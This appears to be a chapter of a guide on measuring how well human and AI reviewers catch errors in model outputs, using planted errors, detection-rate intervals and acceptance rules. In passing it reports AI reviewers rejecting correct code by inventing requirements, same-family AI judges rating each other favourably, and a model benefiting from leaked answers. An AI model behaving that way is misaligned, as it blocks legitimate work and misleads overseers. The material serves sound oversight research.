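In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. He collected 114 circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, each with a correct and a faulty version. Most of the faults were real mistakes made by language models. Twelve models judged one version at a time against its specification, without running the design.

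| Model | Faulty versions approved (misses) | Correct versions rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The twelve models had 59 misses and 325 false alarms in total. Half the versions in this test were faulty, which is unlikely in ordinary work. If 50 of 1,000 designs were faulty and the models' error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would flag about 48 faulty designs and 275 correct ones, so six in seven of its flags would be wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 would also flag about 48 faulty designs, but only 17 correct ones.

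The models rejected correct code for several reasons, including misapplying language rules and adding requirements that were not in the specification. Having a model explain its reasons before giving its verdict helped. With this change and an instruction to trace the code step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The same instruction did not help when the verdict came first.

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a design with a faulty reset, but cited legal syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. A human reviewer who checks only that complaint will find nothing wrong and may approve the design. Overall, though, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts identified the real fault.

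On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 faults made by altering a single operator. A leader who tests an AI reviewer on simple planted errors may therefore overestimate its detection rate. The reference answers also needed checking, and Mahmud removed six further pairs whose "faulty" versions had failed only because of simulator quirks. These pairs had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

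### Bugs that human reviewers let through

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Yang and colleagues measured this with 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the code, and the other half were found only afterward. The AI reviewers were agents that could search a project's files and run code.

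The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the first group of bugs in its top five comments and 64.2% of the second group, which people had missed. The second figure matters more to a review leader because it shows that an AI reviewer can catch many of the errors people miss. It is also the lower figure, which suggests that these errors are harder for the agent too, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

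Yang and colleagues estimate that humans and the agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the test. Nobody in the study worked with the agent, so the estimate comes from their separate results. It counts all the bugs humans caught plus 64.2% of the bugs they missed. People who read the agent's comments first might search less themselves, and the combined rate would then be lower. The true rate is also unknown because the test can't include bugs that nobody has found.

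Agents did worse on two large private codebases, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the whole project. The code author's claims could also mislead them. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what it was supposed to do. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so a record that an agent read a file is weak evidence that the file is correct.

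### AI-written defeaters

Language models can also write defeaters, the recorded reasons for doubting an assurance case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CoDefeater* by giving GPT-3.5, now a very old model, claims from two assurance cases. One case was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beams, and the other was for a small drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that people had written, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

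GPT-3.5 often failed to question unstated assumptions. For example, one claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and GPT-3.5 did not ask, as a human analyst had, whether that was the right signal to monitor. Like Litvak's deleted passages, these assumptions were hard to catch because they were missing from the text.

Further requests produced five new defeaters for the drone that the researchers considered reasonable. One was bird attacks, which do happen. The model also suggested far-fetched problems such as budget constraints, but Gohar and colleagues do not report how many suggestions were useless. Two members of the research team rated the results, so independent analysts might have judged them differently.

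People do not always agree on which AI-written defeaters are good. Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write defeaters for the collider and for a car's cruise control, and two reviewers scored parts of each defeater as 0 (unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated the reviewers' agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

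The lowest figure, for the reasons given in 75 defeaters for the cruise control, overstates the disagreement. Each reviewer gave a 0 to only one of these reasons and a 2 to at least 50. They agreed that nearly all the reasons were usable but disagreed about which ones were specific.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the rating. Its average score was 0.84 out of 1, but its scores against individual reviewers were only 0.43 to 0.69. It also gave most of the disputed defeaters the top rating, so it would do little to help a leader choose among them. It would be better to have AI add defeaters to the list after the analysts have written their own, and have a person decide which ones need evidence.

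### Shared blind spots

Different language models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to almost anyone.

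Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that they will make different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

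Newer evidence supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. An unexpected event also makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation between the models may not come from their similarity.

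The risk is greatest when the reviewing model resembles the one under review. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges that marked an answer correct if it matched their own, so a wrong answer that both models gave counted as right. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Mahmud similarly found that two models judging other models' explanations rated those from their own family more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points in one case.

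A reviewing model closely related to the one that produced an output may make the same mistakes, so its approval is weak evidence that the output is correct. Its objections are still worth checking, because shared mistakes would lead it to miss errors, not to flag them.

These results seem to conflict with Litvak's, in which pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. The difference probably comes from how the researchers combined the systems' outputs. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, while a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent merged three reviews into one ranked list. Reviews from three different models caught a slightly smaller share of bugs before acceptance than three from the same model (66.8% against 68.0%). Using several models helps most when someone reads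 the comments that only one of them made.

### When an AI reviewer adds information

None of these studies tested whether an AI reviewer improves decisions to release a learned model. Before relying on one, the review leader should try it on past items with known answers, including correct items and errors that earlier reviewers missed. It is more likely to add information under these conditions:

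- It catches errors that the human reviewers miss. Its overall detection rate does not show this. If a person finds 12 of 20 errors and the AI reviewer finds 14, it adds between two and eight.
- Its false alarms are few enough for people to check every flag properly. The leader should estimate their number from the share of errors expected in real work, not from a test in which half the items are wrong.
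- The human reviewers record their findings before they see its comments. If there are too many items for this, the leader can hide the comments on a random sample to see what people find without them.
- It has evidence that the model under review lacked, such as the original source, test results or the ability to run the code. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 sometimes found bugs that other models missed because it ran code instead of only reading it.
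- It gives a specific reason for each objection, which a person can test. If that reason proves wrong, the reviewer should still look for other faults before approving the item.

The leader should repeat the trial whenever the AI reviewer's model changes. Between February and July 2026, the best detection rate in Yang and colleagues' open-source test rose from 47.7% to 71.9%, but some newer models missed bugs that older ones had caught. Human reviewers should also keep looking for missing evidence and unstated assumptions, even when the AI reviewer raises no objections.

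## Estimating what reviewers missed and deciding whether to accept the model

After a review, the decision to accept the model depends mainly on the errors the reviewers missed. The review leader can estimate how many there are by testing the reviewers on errors she already knows about.

### Planting errors

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested 14 radiologists this way, with their agreement, during their ordinary work in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 normal ones into the queue under invented names and numbers, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before that. They missed 15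 of the 50 cancers.

A review leader can use the same procedure for a model's outputs. The best errors to plant are ones that the model or an earlier version made and someone later caught. If there are too few of these, a person who knows the subject can alter correct outputs by both changing and deleting material. Litvak's first errors for his psychology papers were so basic that language models found them easily, and he had to remove text from the papers to make the test harder. A second person should confirm that each planted error really is wrong.

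The planted items should look like the others and appear at random places in the queue. Reviewers may know that the queue contains tests, but not where or how many. Afterwards, the leader has to remove every planted error so that none goes into use.

She then counts the planted errors that the reviewers caught and the known correct items that they rejected. Without the second count, a reviewer who flags everything would look perfect. She also needs an interval, because a few dozen errors give only a rough detection rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

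interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of planted errors, p is the share caught, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If reviewers catch 13 of 30, the detection rate is 43% and the interval runs from about 27% to 61%. If they catch 130 of 300, the interval narrows to about 38% to 49%. Having ten people judge the same 30 errors does not narrow the interval as much, because their judgements all depend on how hard those 30 happen to be.

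### The EduPanel experiment

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors to measure how well people check an AI judge. The judge, EduPanel, is built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for its scores. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, each scored 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw EduPanel's 120 scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

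The researchers warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention having changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. They later excluded eight of the changed scores from the analysis, either because the experts had not agreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26, nine were too high and 17 too low. An error counted as caught if the expert gave the changed score an agreement rating of 1 or 2.

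| EduPanel's score | Share of expert ratings that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Planted error, all 26 | 44% |
| Planted error, too high | 51% |
| Planted error, too low | 40% |
| Changed by 2 points | 29% |
| Changed by 3 points | 41% |
| Changed by 4 points | 55% |
| Correct score, all 80 | 10% (false alarms) |

The experts flagged only 55% of the four-point changes, even though these turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. Some of the misses were neutral ratings of 3. A reviewer who must approve or reject can't give a neutral rating, so the detection rate in a real review could be higher.

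The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the 312 judgements on planted errors and 17% of the 960 on correct scores. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it. But the experts had already recorded their own scores, so someone who noticed that EduPanel was wrong had no reason to change anything. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors, about 11 of the 312 judgements, moved towards the planted score and away from the reference answer. Scoring first probably protected the final scores. If the experts had only approved or rejected EduPanel's scores, the errors they didn't flag would have become final scores.

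One researcher set the reference answers after reading EduPanel's comments, which could have favoured the system. The results barely changed when the team used the experts' unaided scores as the reference. However, the experts agreed only moderately with each other in those scores, and teaching quality is more a matter of opinion than whether a program runs. The 44% is therefore reasonable as an illustration, but not as a substitute for a measurement.

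### How many errors remain

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of which are wrong, and reviewers perform as the experts did in the EduPanel experiment. The output count and error rate are invented for illustration, as are the cost figures later in this section.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
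| Total | 1,068 | 8,932 | 10,000 |

Reading all 10,000 outputs has lowered the error rate from 2% to about 1.25% among the accepted outputs (112 of 8,932). Eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms.

In a real review, the leader does not know that there are 200 errors. She knows that a closer look at the flagged outputs confirmed 88, and she has a detection rate from the planted errors. From these she can estimate the rest:

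errors left = errors found × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

With a detection rate of 44%, this gives 112 remaining errors. If she measured the rate by planting 30 errors and reviewers caught 13, the ends of the interval give about 56 and 238 remaining errors. This range is wide, but it is more informative than saying only that reviewers found and corrected 88 errors.

The same arithmetic applies to AI reviewers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. The checker caught 60% of 90 deliberately inserted mistakes, so the paper argues that the checker's counts are probably too low. If natural mistakes were as easy to find as inserted ones, the checker would have missed about 175 in the 60 papers.

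### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer with the same detection rate also misses 56% of the errors. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, both miss about 31% of the errors (0.56 × 0.56), or 63 of the 200. Adding the second reviewer also increases false alarms. If these are independent too, the two reviewers together reject 1,862 correct outputs instead of 980.

Reviewers' misses are seldom independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each of the two reviewers misses 20% of the 100 easy errors and 92% of the 100 hard ones. Each still catches 88 of the 200, but together they now miss 4 of the easy errors and about 85 of the hard ones, or about 89 in total.

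Leaders sometimes estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then catching a second batch:

estimated total = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both

This works if the errors caught by one reviewer are neither easier nor harder than average for the other.

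| | Independent misses | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by each reviewer | 88 | 88 |
| Caught by both | 39 | 65 |
| Caught by at least one | 137 | 111 |
| Missed by both | 63 | 89 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 200 | 120 |

When half the errors are hard, the estimate is 120 instead of 200. The leader would conclude that fewer than ten errors remain when there are 89. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find the easy errors, and the formula gives a lower total the more their findings overlap.

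Sorting the errors by difficulty would correct the estimate in theory. But on average, the reviewers would find less than one hard error in common, and more often than not they would find none, which would make the formula divide by zero. It is safer to treat the overlap estimate as a minimum.

Several studies suggest that misses cluster on hard items. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. They missed the same kind of target both times in up to 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports that pathologists working with an AI model missed a diagnosis in 35 of 312 readings of cancer slides. The model was also wrong in 19 of these 35 readings, and all 19 came from six cases. Anchoring or automation bias may explain part of this,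 because the pathologists had seen the model's wrong answers and had diagnosed four of the six cases correctly without the model.

Litvak's results show the same pattern in AI reviewers. His eleven systems all missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all eleven, found by multiplying their miss rates, would have been 0.015.

### When planted errors are too easy

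The estimate of remaining errors assumes that reviewers catch planted errors as often as natural ones, but the rate for planted errors depends heavily on which errors the leader plants. In the EduPanel experiment, a leader would have measured a detection rate of 29% by planting only two-point errors and 55% by planting only four-point errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system tested on scientific papers caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones.

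People who invent errors also tend to choose ones that someone can prove. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video. One of their videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, a natural error that did not meet this condition. EduPanel flagged it, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who reported lacking the knowledge to judge it.

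Omissions are another common gap. They were the most common kind of error in the 800 consecutive reports checked in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, and Litvak's test showed that they are also hard to catch. A leader who plants errors only by changing numbers and words will therefore probably overestimate the detection rate.

Keeping only errors that a model sometimes misses, as the CriticGPT researchers tried to do, leaves harder errors but not necessarily more natural ones. A better safeguard is to record the kind and severity of every error, estimate a detection rate for each kind, and weight the rates by how often each kind occurs in use. Litvak suggests estimating how common each kind is from the errors reviewers find. If they catch 10% of one kind, the total is probably about ten times the number they found. He points out that this fails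 for any kind that nobody catches.

### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions.

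Evans and colleagues found this effect in radiologists. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in one session in which half the patients had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% when the same mammograms had appeared in the normal queue. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed earlier, so those seven were visible. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, which could also have affected the results, though Evans and colleagues would expect people to try harder when the patients seem real.

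The chance that reviewers miss an error seems to depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

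The share of errors that reviewers catch in one version of a model may overstate the share they will catch in a more accurate later version. In an experiment reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around supposed targets. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but accepted more of its false detections.

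The EduPanel experiment changed 28% of the scores that the experts saw, whereas only 2% of the outputs in the illustration are wrong. If reviewers detect only 30% of the errors at that 2% rate, they find 60 and miss 140. A leader who still assumes a 44% detection rate would estimate that 76 remain.

A leader could remedy this by planting errors as rarely as Evans and colleagues did, but at one error per hundred items, the leader needs 3,000 items to plant 30.

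Planting errors to measure the detection rate can also change that rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. The researchers added trials that contained a target and showed its position after the student answered. Students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, but only the kind that had appeared in the added trials. If all the added targets were Ts, students got no better at finding Os. Airports in many countries similarly project images of weapons into real baggage scans and tell screeners when they have spotted one.

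A leader can use this effect to improve a review by planting errors throughout and giving immediate feedback. She should plant every kind of error that matters and shouldn't expect the same detection rate after the planting stops. If she only wants a measurement, she should withhold feedback until the end. Withholding it may not remove the effect, though, because Becker and colleagues think the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself.

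Having two people search doesn't reliably reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, and pairs of searchers working together did no better. The only remedy that helped was giving searchers short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

### Faulty reference answers

Reference answers can be wrong even after experts have checked them, and these errors distort both model scores and reviewers' measured detection and false alarm rates. If the leader believes an item is correct when it is wrong, a reviewer who catches the error is recorded as raising a false alarm. In the EduPanel experiment, a reference answer based on the 12 experts' first scores would have counted against the system even though the system was right about DNA replication.

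SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. To solve a problem, a model has to fix a fault in real software and pass hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers per problem, to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers missed many faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't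 asked for.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Choosing problems this way was well suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions, but it would have missed most tests that accept wrong ones, because those tests make a model look successful. Reviewers who check reference answers should therefore include some from problems the model was marked as getting right.

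Unexpected successes can also be informative. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In at least one case, its reasoning contained information about the software's later release notes, which suggests that its training data included the answer.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June, after a human review, that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

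The best reference answers come from evidence that the reviewers did not have. Evans and colleagues confirmed the cancers with biopsies and the normal cases with at least two years without signs of disease. When no such evidence exists, the leader can have a few people check a random sample of reference answers slowly and report how many they changed.

### When a sample contains no errors

The leader can also estimate the remaining errors by having someone check a random sample of accepted outputs far more thoroughly. This check finds errors the model made itself, so she doesn't have to guess which kinds to plant.

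If n random, independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n. With an error rate of p, the chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the upper limit is about 1%, as in the example of pedestrians on unlit streets.

The rule assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only 44%, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(0.44 × n), or about 2.3% after 300 clean checks. The rule also fails if someone picked the inputs by hand, because those inputs can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

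In the illustration, where the error rate is 1.25%, a perfect check of 300 accepted outputs would usually find about four errors. Four in 300 is 1.3%, with a Wilson interval from about 0.5% to 3.4%. A sample this size can reveal a bad review but can't reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

### An acceptance rule

The leader first has to decide whether more checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is to check everything when the error rate exceeds the cost of checking divided by the cost of a miss. In its example, a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error costs ten hours, so checking pays above 4.5% (27/600). That assumes a check that catches every error. For a check that doesn't, the cost of a miss has to be multiplied by the share of errors caught:

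break-even error rate = cost of checking one item / (cost of a miss × share of errors caught)

Suppose a second reviewer would need three minutes for each of the 8,932 accepted outputs, and each missed error leads to ten hours of extra work. If she catches 44% of the remaining errors, her review saves time overall as long as more than 1.1% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The actual rate is 1.25%, so she spends 447 hours and prevents 49 errors that would have taken 490 hours. That gain disappears if each of her false alarms takes more than about three minutes to resolve. If half the original errors are hard to catch, she catches only 23 of the remaining 112, or 21%. The break-even error rate then rises to 2.4%, and she spends 447 hours to save 230.

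When further checking no longer pays, the leader can decide on the model itself. A reasonable rule is to accept it only if

upper estimate of the error rate among accepted outputs × cost of a miss < benefit per accepted output

The benefit of using the model is the time it saves per output, minus the time spent on review. Suppose it is 12 minutes. At an error rate of 1.25%, misses lose an average of 7.5 minutes per output, so the model seems worth using. But if the detection rate was estimated from 30 planted errors, as many as 238 errors could remain. That would be 2.7% of the accepted outputs, and the average loss would be 16 minutes per output. Because this could exceed the benefit, the leader should not accept the model yet.

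Planting more errors could change this decision. If reviewers caught 130 of 300 planted errors, the upper estimate would fall to about 144 remaining errors, or just under 10 minutes per output, and the model would pass. Planting all 300 in this batch would more than double the number of errors in it and probably make the reviewers more alert, so the leader should spread them over several batches.

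The rule uses an average, so she should apply it to each important subgroup as well as to the whole. She also needs a separate limit for errors that no saving of time can justify, such as a fatal drug dose. To show that fewer than one output in 10,000 has such an error, she would need to check about 30,000 random outputs and find none, with each check good enough to catch the error. This is impractical for most reviews, so the sensible alternative is a safeguard outside the model, such as a fixed maximum dose.

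The costs, the benefit and the limits should be written down before anyone sees the results, just like the required scores. No experiment has tested whether this rule leads to better release decisions. Its main advantage is that anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which number they dispute.

### What the record must contain

An outsider should be able to repeat the calculations from the record. "Reviewers detected 43% of errors" is not enough, because it could mean 13 of 30 or 130 of 300. It could also mean that they caught nearly all the blatant errors and almost none of the subtle ones. Besides each reviewer's first judgements, the record should contain:

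- the version of the model, the source and dates of the items, and how the leader selected them
- every planted error, with its kind and severity, who made it, and which reviewers caught it
- the share of items that contained planted errors, what reviewers knew about the test, and when they received feedback
- any planted errors that the leader later excluded, with the reason
- the number of correct items that each reviewer rejected, and how many errors both reviewers caught
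- who set the reference answers, whether they had seen the model's output first, and how many answers they later changed
- the results of any random sample of accepted items, including how thoroughly someone checked it
- the costs and limits in the acceptance rule, with the date when the leader fixed them and the name of anyone who changed them later

Dong and colleagues come close to this standard. They released each expert's anonymous ratings, the complete list of planted errors, and their reasons for excluding some. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the 44% and test whether it depends on the exclusions. The reference answers came from one researcher's judgement, so outsiders can't reproduce them, but they can replace them with the experts' unaided scores and see what changes.
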